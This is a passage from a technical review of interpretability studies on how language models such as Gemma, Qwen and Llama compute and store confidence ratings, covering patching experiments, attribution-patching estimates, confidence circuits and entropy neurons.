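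Restoring the vector at the final colon brought back nearly all the confidence, but only after about layer 30. This result is nearly automatic for any patch at the last position in late layers. The result at the newline is more informative because restoring that single vector partly undid the effects of the corrupted answer, even though everything between the newline and the final colon still carried them.

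In the reverse test, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced the activation at one position with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence prompts. They ran this mean ablation on 400 questions per layer and position. Ablating the newline disrupted the ratings most at layer 25, and ablating the final colon did so from about layer 30 on. Ablating the token after the newline had no effect.

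The researchers argue that an average of high and low confidence doesn't represent medium confidence, just as the average of the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't mean "mediocre". So they measured how often the rating changed and how far the logit difference fell, but did not interpret the direction of the change.

The disruption, like the recovery, was only partial. This places the newline between the extremes in the toy circuits above, since some of the information the model uses passes through it, but not all. Neither test shows that the newline holds an assessment, because restoring its activation also restores whatever it holds about "architect" itself, and the model might compute a rating from that at the final colon.

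### What a swap between questions adds

The earlier experiment, which copies activations between questions, can distinguish whether the newline stores an assessment of the answer or the answer's content. These two explanations predict different results for the four combinations of high and low ratings.

| Rating of the receiving question | Rating of the donor question | If the newline holds only content | If the newline holds confidence |
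|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Some disruption | Some disruption |
| High | Low | Equal disruption | A larger fall in the rating |
| Low | Low | Some disruption | Some disruption |
| Low | High | Equal disruption | A larger rise in the rating |

Suppose the newline activation from a donor question about a river is copied into a question about Feilden's occupation. The copied activation has no information about Feilden's occupation, whether Gemma's confidence in the river answer was high or low. If Gemma based its rating on the content at the newline, that content would be equally irrelevant in both cases. The rating can follow the donor's rating only if the newline holds something that has the same meaning across questions. Restoring the newline within one prompt can't test this, because it restores the content and the assessment together.

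Swapping in activations from low-confidence questions lowered high confidence ratings, and swapping in activations from high-confidence questions raised low ones. Both changes were larger than the disruption caused by activations from a question with a similar rating. The effect at the newline peaked at layer 26 and appeared in the ratings, the logit differences and the share of ratings that changed. Swaps at the final colon produced the same pattern in later layers, but swaps at the token after the newline did not.

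Each receiving question got both kinds of donor, so differences between the receiving questions cancel out. One weakness is that Gemma gave a low rating to only 221 of the available questions, so the 400 low-confidence cases include repeats.

This is the strongest result in the study, but it leaves open what the shared signal is. Donors with high and low ratings probably differ in other ways, such as how often the answer is right or how well known the subject is. A signal for "obscure subject" would also carry over from one question to another, and later layers could turn it into a low rating. The swap therefore rules out content tied to one question and shows that later layers use a general signal related to confidence, but it doesn't show that this signal is a finished estimate of the chance of being right.

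### Following the signal by blocking attention

The experiments so far changed what a position holds. To find out which positions exchange information, Kumaran and colleagues used a method from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). It sets the attention weights from one position to another to zero in chosen layers, so that no head in those layers can read the second position directly from the first. If the output changes, the model was using that connection.

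Geva and colleagues developed the method for prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model completes with "Apple". In two GPT models, they found that many facts about the subject accumulate at its last token over the early layers. Later layers copy the relevant fact from there to the final position. Blocking this step lowered the probability of the correct completion by up to 60%. Factual recall is therefore a precedent for a model computing and storing more information than the prompt has required so far, then retrieving part of it later.

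The researchers used two prompts in the confidence experiments: the long prompt with ten phrases, and a short one that asks only for a digit from 0 to 9 and has far fewer tokens between the newline and the final colon. They tested the short prompt on 500 questions, blocking 12 neighbouring layers at a time.

| Prompt | Blocked route | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Final colon reading the token after the newline (control) | about 10% |
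| Short | Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | Final colon reading the newline | about 21%, at layers 30–36 |
| Short | Newline reading the answer | about 20%, at layers 22–28 |
| Long | Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10%, same as control |
| Long | Final colon reading the newline | no effect |
| Long | All later tokens reading the newline | 20% |
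| Long | All later tokens reading the last answer token | 50% |
| Long | The same, except that the newline can still read it | 20% |
| Long | All later tokens reading any answer token | 70% |
| Long | The same, except that the newline can still read them | 40% |

The results for the short prompt fit cached retrieval well. Cutting the final colon off from the question and answer changed no more ratings than cutting it off from the control token, so the colon doesn't seem to get information directly from the answer. Cutting the colon off from the newline changed twice as many. The newline depended on the answer, about 6 to 8 layers earlier. The signal thus seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the final colon.

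Some of the control's 10% may be a general effect of removing attention. If so, the direct route from the newline accounts for about 11 of the 21 percentage points. Four out of five ratings stayed the same even when that route was blocked. Of the routes into the final colon that were blocked, this was the only one where blocking also clearly lowered the logit difference.

With the long prompt, there was no sign of the direct route. Blocking the final colon from attending to the newline had no effect, but blocking every later token from attending to it changed 20% of the ratings. Some of the hundred or so instruction tokens probably attend to the newline and pass the signal on, so it can still reach the colon through many other routes when the direct one is blocked. The researchers did not identify these tokens.

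The last two rows of the table also weaken the study's case against the model computing its confidence on request. When only the newline could attend to the answer, 40% of the ratings still changed. Some of this may be general damage from blocking so many connections, but it may also mean that tokens in the instructions normally attend to the answer directly. Those tokens come after the request has begun, so the model could assess the answer there and send the result to the final colon. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence against a fresh assessment at the colon than against one at the instruction tokens.

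Geva and colleagues say their method tests where information moves, not where it resides. Blocking one window of layers can miss information that moved in earlier layers, so Kumaran and colleagues advise caution about null results. With the long prompt, they also blocked the final colon from attending to the question and answer in every layer, which helps address this problem.

### Comparison with the answer probability

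Storage at the newline would be less interesting if the model stored only a summary of its answer tokens' probabilities, because its confidence rating would then just be a delayed report of them. To test this, the researchers tried to predict verbal confidence on 3,000 questions, first from the answer's token probabilities alone and then from those probabilities together with the activations at the newline.

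They summarised the log-probabilities of the answer tokens by their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and by the values for the first and last token. The minimum was the best single predictor and accounted for 10.1% of the variance in verbal confidence, while the mean accounted for 8.4%. All six together accounted for 10.0%, slightly less than the minimum alone, because the researchers scored the predictions on questions left out of the fitting, where redundant predictors can reduce accuracy.

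The contribution of the activations is the improvement over this baseline:

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{probabilities}}$$

*R²* is the share of the variance that a linear regression accounts for. The probabilities alone accounted for 10%, and adding the layer-40 activations at the newline raised the total to about 48%. The newline therefore very likely holds more than a summary of the answer probability.

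This comparison may favor the activations, because they come from the same run as the rating, whereas the probabilities come from the earlier run in which Gemma wrote its answers. As Kim and Kang showed, the probability of a fixed answer can change a great deal with the text before it, so probabilities from the rating prompt might have predicted the ratings better. But the use of different runs can't fully explain why the probabilities predicted the ratings poorly, because Gemma also rated its answers in the earlier run, and the mean log-probability from that run accounted for only 4.9% of the variance in those ratings.

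The six summaries also cover only the answer the model gave, not how much probability it gave to competing answers or how often it would repeat the same answer if asked several times. The newline might hold this information without holding any separate assessment of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the 38% as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The regression supports their claim that the signal contains more than token probabilities, but it doesn't identify what else the signal contains.

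The layers also don't match exactly, since the 38% comes from layer 40, while steering, restoring and swapping at the newline worked best between layers 21 and 26. The information read from the newline at layer 40 may be a later version of the signal that affected the rating, and some of it may never reach the final colon.

Further tests targeted the colon after "Answer", the token just before the answer. If the stored signal reflected only how familiar the question was, it might already be present there. Steering at this colon did not significantly change the rating, restoring it after corruption recovered nothing, and ablating it had no more effect than ablating the control token. A probe predicted verbal confidence much less accurately from the colon than from the newline. A signal based on the question alone could still form at another position, but these results suggest that the model's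 assessment depends on the answer.

### Room for other pathways

The main pattern also appeared when Gemma gave ratings from 0 to 100 and when Qwen2.5-7B chose among the ten phrases. In both cases, the newline mattered in earlier layers than the final colon, although steering was weaker in Qwen. On multiple-choice questions, where Gemma gave mostly high ratings, the swap mainly raised low ratings.

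Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, departed most clearly from the pattern. When the researchers corrupted the question, reasoning and answer together, restoring the newline still recovered a substantial part of the confidence. Swapping newline activations also moved the ratings, mostly upwards in low-confidence cases, possibly because Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain". But ablating the newline had no more effect than ablating the control token, so that test alone would suggest the newline is irrelevant.

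Probes showed that information about the rating increased over the course of the reasoning and was about as easy to read at the last reasoning token as at the newline. If the final colon can get the information from either place, that would explain why the newline is sufficient to restore some confidence but not necessary for it, as in the toy circuit where either head suffices. The researchers propose this explanation but did not test it by ablating both places together. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, the follow-up by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), found such redundancy in Gemma when the model had to judge whether its answer was right. Ablating the newline alone had no effect, but ablating it together with the last answer token did more damage than ablating the answer token alone.

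The partial recovery in Gemma has the same two possible explanations. Restoring one layer at one position leaves corrupted activations everywhere else, and these may work against the restored signal. In that case, 24.3% understates the importance of the newline. Alternatively, much of the confidence signal may normally pass through other positions, such as the last answer token or the instruction tokens. Restoring several positions at once would help distinguish these explanations, but the study restored only one at a time.

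Other research raises doubts about how much a model's confidence depends on its answer. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, sampled up to 30 answers per question from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that, in most cases, the probabilities of the possible confidence ratings barely changed from one answer to another. Kim and Kang likewise found that correct answers were rated on average only 0.056 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than another model's wrong answers to the same questions. The two ratings were equal in 46% of pairs, and the correct answer's rating was lower in 22%.

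These results are consistent with the route from the answer to the newline. Replacing an answer with average embeddings removes it, while Seo and colleagues replaced one plausible answer with another. A signal could depend on whether there is a plausible answer of the right kind, but barely on whether that answer is "architect" or "politician". Zhao and colleagues found something similar in smaller models, where the components that write high ratings respond to the answer but barely to whether it is correct. Gemma's ratings contain some information about correctness (AUROC 0.71), but the interventions don't show how much of it passes through the newline.

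The wording of the request may also matter. Kumaran and colleagues did not test paraphrases or instructions to sound confident or uncertain. The newline comes before the request, so its activations can't depend on the request's wording. Any effect of the wording would have to arise later, in the instructions or at the final colon. A tendency to write high numbers could also arise there, even if the signal at the newline were accurate. The study does not identify which attention heads read the newline or which components turn the signal into a rating.

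## Finding the attention heads and MLP layers that write confidence

The search by position and layer did not identify which components turn a stored signal into a confidence rating. Zhao and colleagues looked for these components in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They scored the connections between components, then added up the scores for each attention head and MLP layer.

### More than half a million connections

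An edge is a connection from the output of one component to an input of a later one. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one head's contribution to a single later MLP while every other component still receives the original. An MLP has one input, and an attention head has three, called the query, key and value. Queries and keys determine the attention weights, and values are the information the head moves. Each of Qwen's 612 components can feed every input that comes after it. Including the edges from the token embeddings and those into the logits, Qwen has 527,743 edges. Llama-3.2-3B has fewer layers but more heads in each, and 693,267 edges in total.

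Exact patching needs one run for each edge on each prompt pair, so 200 pairs would take more than 105 million runs of Qwen. Patching smaller units takes even more runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion places to patch in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, if each neuron is patched separately at each position of a 1,024-token prompt.

### Estimating a patch from the gradient

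Attribution patching, a method that goes back to the researcher Neel Nanda, replaces these runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the confidence measure *M* changes as one nudges each number in a component's input. If the input *v* changes by a small amount *δ*, then

$$M(v+\delta) \approx M(v) + \delta \cdot \nabla_v M$$

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Patching an edge changes the receiver's input by the difference between the sender's outputs in the two runs. The estimated effect of the edge from *a* to *b* is therefore

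$$\text{score}(a \to b) = \left(z_a^{\text{clean}} - z_a^{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial v_b}$$

where *z* is the sender's output and *v* the receiver's input. An edge scores low if the sender's output is nearly the same for "architect" and "politician", or if the rating hardly depends on the receiver's input. Two ordinary runs supply all the outputs. One backward pass, which works from the measure back through the layers, supplies the gradient at every input. So three passes score all 527,743 edges for a pair of prompts.

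The weakness is that a gradient describes the slope at one point, while a patch can be a large step. In an invented example, a head writes only two numbers along its edge to a late MLP. They are (4, 1) in the clean run and (0, 3) in the corrupted run, a difference of (4, −2). Each unit of the first number raises the measure by 2 until that number reaches 2, and further increases have no effect. Each unit of the second number lowers the measure by 0.5. Going from the corrupted to the clean output therefore raises the measure by 5, with 4 coming from the first number and 1 from the second.

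| Where one takes the gradient | Gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | (0, −0.5) | 0 + 1 = 1.0 |
| Corrupted run | (2, −0.5) | 8 + 1 = 9.0 |
| Average of five points between the runs | (0.8, −0.5) | 3.2 + 1 = 4.2 |
| Exact patch | | 5.0 |

In the clean run, the first number is already past the point where it matters, so its gradient is zero and the estimate misses most of the effect. This is the saturation problem. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address it with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring which inputs matter to a network. They average the gradient over *m* points on a straight line between the two runs:

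$$\text{score}_{\text{IG}}(a \to b) = \left(z_a^{\text{clean}} - z_a^{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial v_b}\right|_{x_k}, \qquad x_k = x^{\text{corrupted}} + \frac{k}{m}\left(x^{\text{clean}} - x^{\text{corrupted}}\right)$$

With five points, the first number in the example takes the values 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. Its gradient is 2 at the first two values and 0 at the other three, which gives the average of 0.8. More points would bring the estimate closer to 5, but Hanna and colleagues found that five points were enough in practice, and Zhao and colleagues also used five.

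The *x* in the formula stands for the embeddings of the whole prompt. Blending them gives gradients for all edges at once at each step, but it also moves every other component along the line. An exact patch of one edge would not do that, so the averaged score is still an approximation. Hanna and colleagues compared it with exact patching in GPT-2 small on six tasks. The averaged scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact ones on every task, higher than the plain scores did, although their total error was not consistently smaller. On the sentences about John and Mary, a circuit chosen by exact patching soon recovered over 80% of the logit difference, while circuits chosen by either estimate levelled off at about 60%.

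### What the estimates miss

Kramár and colleagues studied the plain method in 2024, in models with up to 12 billion parameters, and found two common ways it can miss an important component. One is saturation inside attention. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a tiny change in its query barely changes the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a full patch might shift the attention to other tokens. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for the computation that follows.

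The other is cancellation. Suppose a head raises the confidence measure by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.5. If the estimate overstates the reduction by 10%, the total comes out as 5.0 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues disrupt such cancellations by repeating the backward pass, each time setting the gradient through one layer to zero, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

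Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates only to rank components for exact patching, starting with the highest score. This quickly exposes false positives, because a component with an inflated score has little effect when patched, but it misses false negatives, because nobody patches components far down the list. To check for false negatives, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large an overlooked effect could still be.

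More recently, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) confirmed that the errors can be large. Zhang and Wang average the error over the five most important components and express it as a share of the range of true effects. The plain method's error was 15–22% on the John and Mary sentences and 42–69% on factual prompts with a random word swapped in. Averaging along a path, separately for each head, cut the error in GPT-2 from 18% to 3% on the sentences but still left errors of 32–64% on the factual prompts. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimate. Zhang and Wang can flag many such cases without an exact patch by computing the next term of the expansion, which depends on how the slope changes, and comparing its size with the estimate.

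MLP layers seem especially hard to score. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only 0.006 between plain and exact scores for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. It rose to 0.956 when they replaced the gradient with coefficients computed by holding some parts of the network, such as attention weights, constant. None of these tests used confidence ratings, so the size of the error for confidence is uncertain, but it could matter because most of the components that Zhao and colleagues found are MLPs.

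### The components in Qwen and Llama

Zhao and colleagues used three question sets: PopQA (14,267 questions about people and things), NQOpen (3,610 questions from Google searches), and MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects). They kept only the questions the model got wrong, put the true answer into the corrupted prompt, and traced only the cases where this sharply lowered the two-set logit difference.

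The researchers scored every edge with integrated gradients, then ranked the components by the total score of their edges. Layer numbers start at zero, so the last layer is 35 in Qwen and 27 in Llama.

| Model | In the top ten on all three datasets | Largest effect when ablated alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | MLPs 24, 25, 26, 27, 28, 30 and 35; head 5 of layer 24 | MLP 30, then MLPs 35 and 26 |
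| Llama-3.2-3B | MLPs 0, 14, 23, 25 and 27; head 3 of layer 14, head 18 of layer 13 | Head 3 of layer 14, then MLP 27 and head 18 of layer 13 |

In Qwen, most of the highest-scoring components are MLPs in the last third of the network. Llama's top components are more mixed and include several MLPs from the first five layers. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on two of the datasets. Nine of its top ten components were the same on both, and almost all were again MLPs from the middle to the end of the network.

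Zhao and colleagues take the overlap between datasets as evidence for a stable mechanism behind overconfidence. The overlap shows that the list of components doesn't depend on one set of questions. But the model was always measured on the same task, writing a rating from 0 to 99, and some components might rank high on any task. Li and Subramani (2026) found this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which used the same method to trace six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. Removing a task's circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs.

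A fair test of whether these components are specific to confidence would therefore compare them with the components used for other tasks on the same prompts. Zhao and colleagues made one such comparison, with the circuit that produces the answer, and found little overlap. This suggests that the components are somewhat specific to confidence.

The list may also depend on the scoring method. Li and Subramani traced each task a second time with the coefficients of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. On average, only 23% of the components found by either method for a task were found by both, which is less than the 56% overlap between integrated-gradient circuits for two different tasks.

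### Keeping the circuit and removing it

High scores don't show that the selected edges work together, so researchers also test the circuit as a whole. One test, faithfulness, measures how much of the behaviour the circuit recovers on its own. The model runs on the clean prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted run. As Zhao and colleagues added edges in order of their scores, faithfulness passed 70% at 2,000 to 3,000 edges and levelled off above 85%. Three thousand edges are less than 0.6% of the total in either model. Faithfulness depends on how researchers corrupt the rest of the network, but a randomly distributed signal would be unlikely to fit into so few edges.

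Completeness, as Zhao and colleagues define it, measures what is lost when one removes the circuit and leaves everything else in place:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{circuit removed}}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

(Some other studies use the same word for how much of the behaviour survives removal, so lower is better.) The test shows whether other routes can replace the circuit. A faithful circuit could still fail the test if the model had a second, equally good set of edges.

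| Model and dataset | Clean measure | Loss on removing 3,000 edges | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 10.05 | 7.92 | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 9.68 | 7.25 | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 4.79 | 3.56 | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 4.55 | 3.37 | 74.1% |

The circuit may carry nearly all of the difference between the two prompts. In the control experiments on Qwen and PopQA, swapping the answer itself lowered the measure by 7.07 in one sample and 8.50 in another. Removing the circuit lowered it by 7.92, which is about the same. The remaining quarter of the measure could be a preference for high numbers that both prompts share. The formula would include such a preference because it divides by the whole clean measure, but this kind of trace cannot locate it because it covers only the part that changes with the answer.

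The approximate scores also vary with the data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the prompts for three language tasks 100 times and retraced the circuit each time, in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter Llama models. On average, two such circuits shared only 56% of their combined edges. They tentatively suggest 80% as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Zhao and colleagues don't report such a test. Their lists of components are probably more stable than their lists of edges, because Li and Subramani found that whole heads and MLPs recur across examples far more reliably than smaller units do.

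### Ablating the top ten components

Zhao and colleagues checked the ranking by exact patching. They replaced the activation of each of the ten highest-scoring components with its corrupted activation at the last position of the prompt.

Several early MLPs in Llama had scored high but had no effect. These were MLPs 0, 1 and 2 on PopQA, and MLPs 0, 3 and 4 on NQOpen. The estimates alone would have placed MLP 0 first or second on every dataset. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these layers pass information along but don't drive the rating themselves.

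The ablation supports a narrower conclusion, because it covers only the last position of the prompt. The text there is identical in both runs, and the earliest layers can have brought in little information about the answer. An early MLP's output at that position will therefore be almost the same for "architect" as for "politician", so swapping it can have little effect. The result rules out the early MLPs only as components that write the rating at the last position. At the position of the answer, where they process the word itself, they could still be essential to producing the rating.

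Ablating all ten components together lowered Qwen's measure on PopQA by 8.5, while the effects of ablating each one separately add up to about 20.3. In the toy circuit that needed both heads, the separate losses also added up to more than the joint loss. Qwen's late MLPs probably depend on one another in a similar way. If one MLP responds to what an earlier one added to the residual stream, ablating the earlier one also removes part of the later one's contribution.

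Part of the joint effect follows from where these components are in the model. Eight of the ten on PopQA are among Qwen's last twelve MLPs. Replacing most of the late MLP outputs at the last position comes close to replacing the model's output, which would transfer the lower rating by construction. The study doesn't test how much effect ten other late components have, and it measured the effects of ablation on the same cases it used to rank the components.

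*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) uses a stricter design to study a related question, how a model's own "yes" or "no" affects its next answer. It ranks heads by attribution patching on half of the data, then tests the top-ranked heads with exact patching on the other half and compares them with random heads. In the smallest models, the top ten heads accounted for the whole effect or more, while ten random heads accounted for at most a tenth. The top ten's share fell to 41–79% in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 28–40% in models with 70 to 72 billion, so a circuit that is compact at 3 billion parameters may not be compact in a much larger model.

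### Replacing the answer with another wrong answer

Replacing a wrong answer with the correct one, such as "architect" with "politician", changes the answer's meaning, its tokens and sometimes its length, as well as its correctness. The resulting drop in confidence therefore isn't enough to show that these components make the model overconfident in its errors. To address this, Zhao and colleagues repeated the trace for Qwen on PopQA with four replacements.

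| Replacement | Feilden example | Mean change in measure | Top ten shared with original trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Another name for the true answer | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer of the same type | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

Answers like "priest", which is as wrong for Feilden as "architect", lowered the measure by 91% as much as the true answer did (−7.71 versus −8.50), and the trace returned the same ten components. "Board game", which isn't an occupation, lowered it slightly more than the true answer. The small gap between "priest"-like answers and the true answer isn't good evidence of sensitivity to the truth, because the researchers picked these cases for how much the true answer lowered the measure. That selection inflates the average drop for the true answer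 but not for the other three replacements.

So the two runs differ mostly in whether the answer is the model's own or some other answer. Zhao and colleagues accept this and now describe the components as writing a rating that depends on which answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. They also suggest that the circuit may impose high confidence by default. That doesn't follow from the trace, which found components that respond strongly to a change of answer and can't detect a default shared by both runs.

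The components might instead respond to the probability the model assigns to the answer. Qwen answered "architect", so it presumably gave that answer a higher probability than "priest" or "board game", and the components could be passing this difference on to the rating. The rating would then be too high because the model is wrong about Feilden, even though the components that write the rating work properly. The four replacements cannot distinguish this explanation from one in which the model recognises its own answer. It would help to compare wrong answers that are almost as probable under the model as its own answer with wrong answers that are very improbable.

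### Other wordings and opposite cases

Zhao and colleagues also varied the request for a rating, again for Qwen on PopQA.

| Request | Mean change in measure | Top ten shared with original trace |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | −7.07 | 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | −10.63 | 8 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | −3.75 | 7 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | −3.35 | 6 |

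Some of the ten components stay the same under all four wordings, but up to four change, and the strongest effect is three times the weakest. The effect may be smaller on the scale from 0 to 100 partly because the measure counts a rating of 100 towards low confidence, since it starts with 1. The choice of high and low numbers on the original scale mattered less. With four other pairs of high and low sets, at least nine of the ten components stayed the same.

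As a last control, Zhao and colleagues traced the cases they had set aside because the truth raised the confidence rating. The ten highest-scoring components included heads in layers 26, 28 and 35 and MLPs 13 and 19, and none of the ten were on the original list. The researchers think this suggests that the original circuit is specific to cases in which confidence collapses.

The difference between the two lists would be surprising if the late MLPs write ratings in general, because the same components should then raise the rating in some cases and lower it in others. The ranking method could explain the difference. In the opposite cases, the clean prompt has the lower rating, so a component that does the same job gets a score with the opposite sign. Ranking scores from most positive to most negative would put that component at the bottom of the list, so the two lists would differ even if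 the same components set the rating in both. The study doesn't state whether it ranked scores by sign or by size. If it ranked them by size, Qwen has at least two sets of components that affect its ratings, and the cases used in a trace determine which set it finds.

Selecting cases by their response also limits what the answer-substitution control can show. In every selected case, the model rated the correct answer far below its own wrong one. It probably hadn't learned that Feilden was a politician, so it had no basis for rating "politician" above "priest". This lack of knowledge might explain why the components didn't respond to whether an answer was true. On questions where the model has learned the answer, the same components might distinguish right from wrong quite well. Zhao and colleagues left out every question that the model had answered correctly, so the trace doesn't show whether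 justified high ratings come from the same components. Intervening on the ten components did improve calibration on the full datasets, so they at least influence ratings beyond the selected cases.

Kramár and colleagues avoid cancellation without excluding any cases by taking the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompt pairs. A component that raises some ratings and lowers others therefore still gets a high score. One could apply this method to all the wrong answers, and also to right answers replaced with wrong ones. If the late MLPs scored highest again, they would be general writers of confidence. Otherwise, the name "overconfidence circuit" would be better justified.

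## Finding neurons and features that raise or lower confidence

An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so knowing that one layer raises the rating for "architect" leaves most of the mechanism unexplained. To look inside MLPs, some researchers study individual neurons, while others train a second network to break activations down into learned features, which are often easier to interpret. Most of these studies measure the probability the model gives its next token, or whether it answers a question at all, and few concern ratings like 90.

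### How a neuron can flatten a prediction

A next-token distribution is sharp when one token has most of the probability and flat when many tokens share it. The usual measure of flatness is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here *p* is the probability of each token. Entropy is 0 when a single token has all the probability, and it rises as the distribution flattens. Entropy is closely related to the answer probability. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures confidence with both entropy and the average log-probability of the tokens a model writes, and reports that one tends to fall as the other rises.

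Shrinking all the logits by the same factor flattens the distribution, as in this example with three tokens:

| Logits | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

Halving the logits lowers the top probability from 0.87 to 0.67 but doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. A model that always picks the top token would write the same text with less confidence.

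Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how some neurons in the last layer do roughly this. Earlier work on GPT-2 had named them entropy neurons. Their output weights are unusually large, yet the vectors the neurons add to the residual stream hardly favour any token over another. This is puzzling because training penalises large weights, so they should persist only if they improve the model's predictions.

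The explanation lies in the last two steps of a transformer. LayerNorm, a normalisation step, subtracts the average of the final vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The output matrix then converts the result to logits. Without the subtraction and some learned constants, the two steps are

$$z = W_U\,\frac{x}{\sigma(x)}$$

where *x* is the final residual stream vector, *σ(x)* its standard deviation, *W* the output matrix and *z* the logits. In GPT-2 small, the matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional space barely affect any logit. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an effective null space, and found that entropy neurons write almost entirely into it. Such a neuron leaves the part of *x* that the matrix reads unchanged, but it makes *x* longer. The normalisation then divides by a larger number, and all the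 logits shrink together.

Suppose *x* has length 10 and gives the logits 4, 2 and 0. A neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 that lies in the null space, at a right angle to *x*. The sum has length √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20. Since the vector is now twice as long, the normalisation halves the part that the matrix reads, and the logits become 2, 1 and 0.

### Freezing the normalisation

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in the model's loss, which is the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next. They computed the logits after the ablation in two ways:

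$$z_{\text{total}} = W_U\,\frac{x'}{\sigma(x')}, \qquad z_{\text{direct}} = W_U\,\frac{x'}{\sigma(x)}$$

Here *x′* is the final vector after the ablation. The first version lets the normalisation respond to the ablation, while the second freezes it at its original value. Any effect that disappears in the second version must have passed through the normalisation. The researchers compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens of text. Freezing the normalisation removed a substantial part of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for the random neurons. The same pattern appeared in models up to Llama 2 7B.

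In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant in place of *σ(x)*. The resulting models were only slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text. The researchers confirmed that the entropy neurons are inactive in these models, which fits the explanation, since the neurons no longer have a variable scale to act on.

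The finding also shows a limitation of direct logit attribution, a common shortcut that estimates a component's effect by multiplying its output by the output matrix with the normalisation held fixed. The method misses changes in the normalisation, through which entropy neurons act. Even for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues found that its average error was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect.

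Entropy neurons could also distort a trace of a written rating. Suppose one of them halves the logits just before the model writes 90, so the logit difference between the set of high numbers and the set of low numbers falls from 6 to 3. The digit 9 still has the highest logit and the rating stays at 90, but the smaller difference could be mistaken for a loss of confidence. Checking whether the top token changes would catch this error.

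### Neurons tied to token frequency

When the context gives little guidance, a model can reasonably fall back on predicting each token in proportion to its overall frequency. Stolfo and colleagues tested for this in Pythia 410M, a small model with public training data. The higher the entropy of the model's predictions, the closer they were to these overall frequencies.

To find neurons that control this distance, the researchers defined a frequency direction in logit space, whose value for each token is the token's log frequency minus the average log frequency. They repeated the ablation test, but held the logits' component along this direction constant instead of the normalisation. For some last-layer neurons, ablation then had much less effect on the loss. Unlike entropy neurons, these token-frequency neurons change the logits directly, by raising or lowering the logits of common tokens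 relative to those of rare ones.

When one of them, neuron 417 in layer 23, is more active, the model's predictions become flatter and closer to the token frequencies. Yet the neuron unexpectedly makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so moving towards the true frequencies means making those tokens less likely.

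### A case study with repeated text

The clearest example of an entropy neuron's effect comes from repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 sequences, each made of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can predict the second half by copying the first, so its loss and entropy fell sharply in the second half. One entropy neuron, number 2378 in the last layer, also became much more active. When the researchers capped its activation at its average from the first half, the entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more certain. Capping two other entropy neurons slightly raised the entropy.

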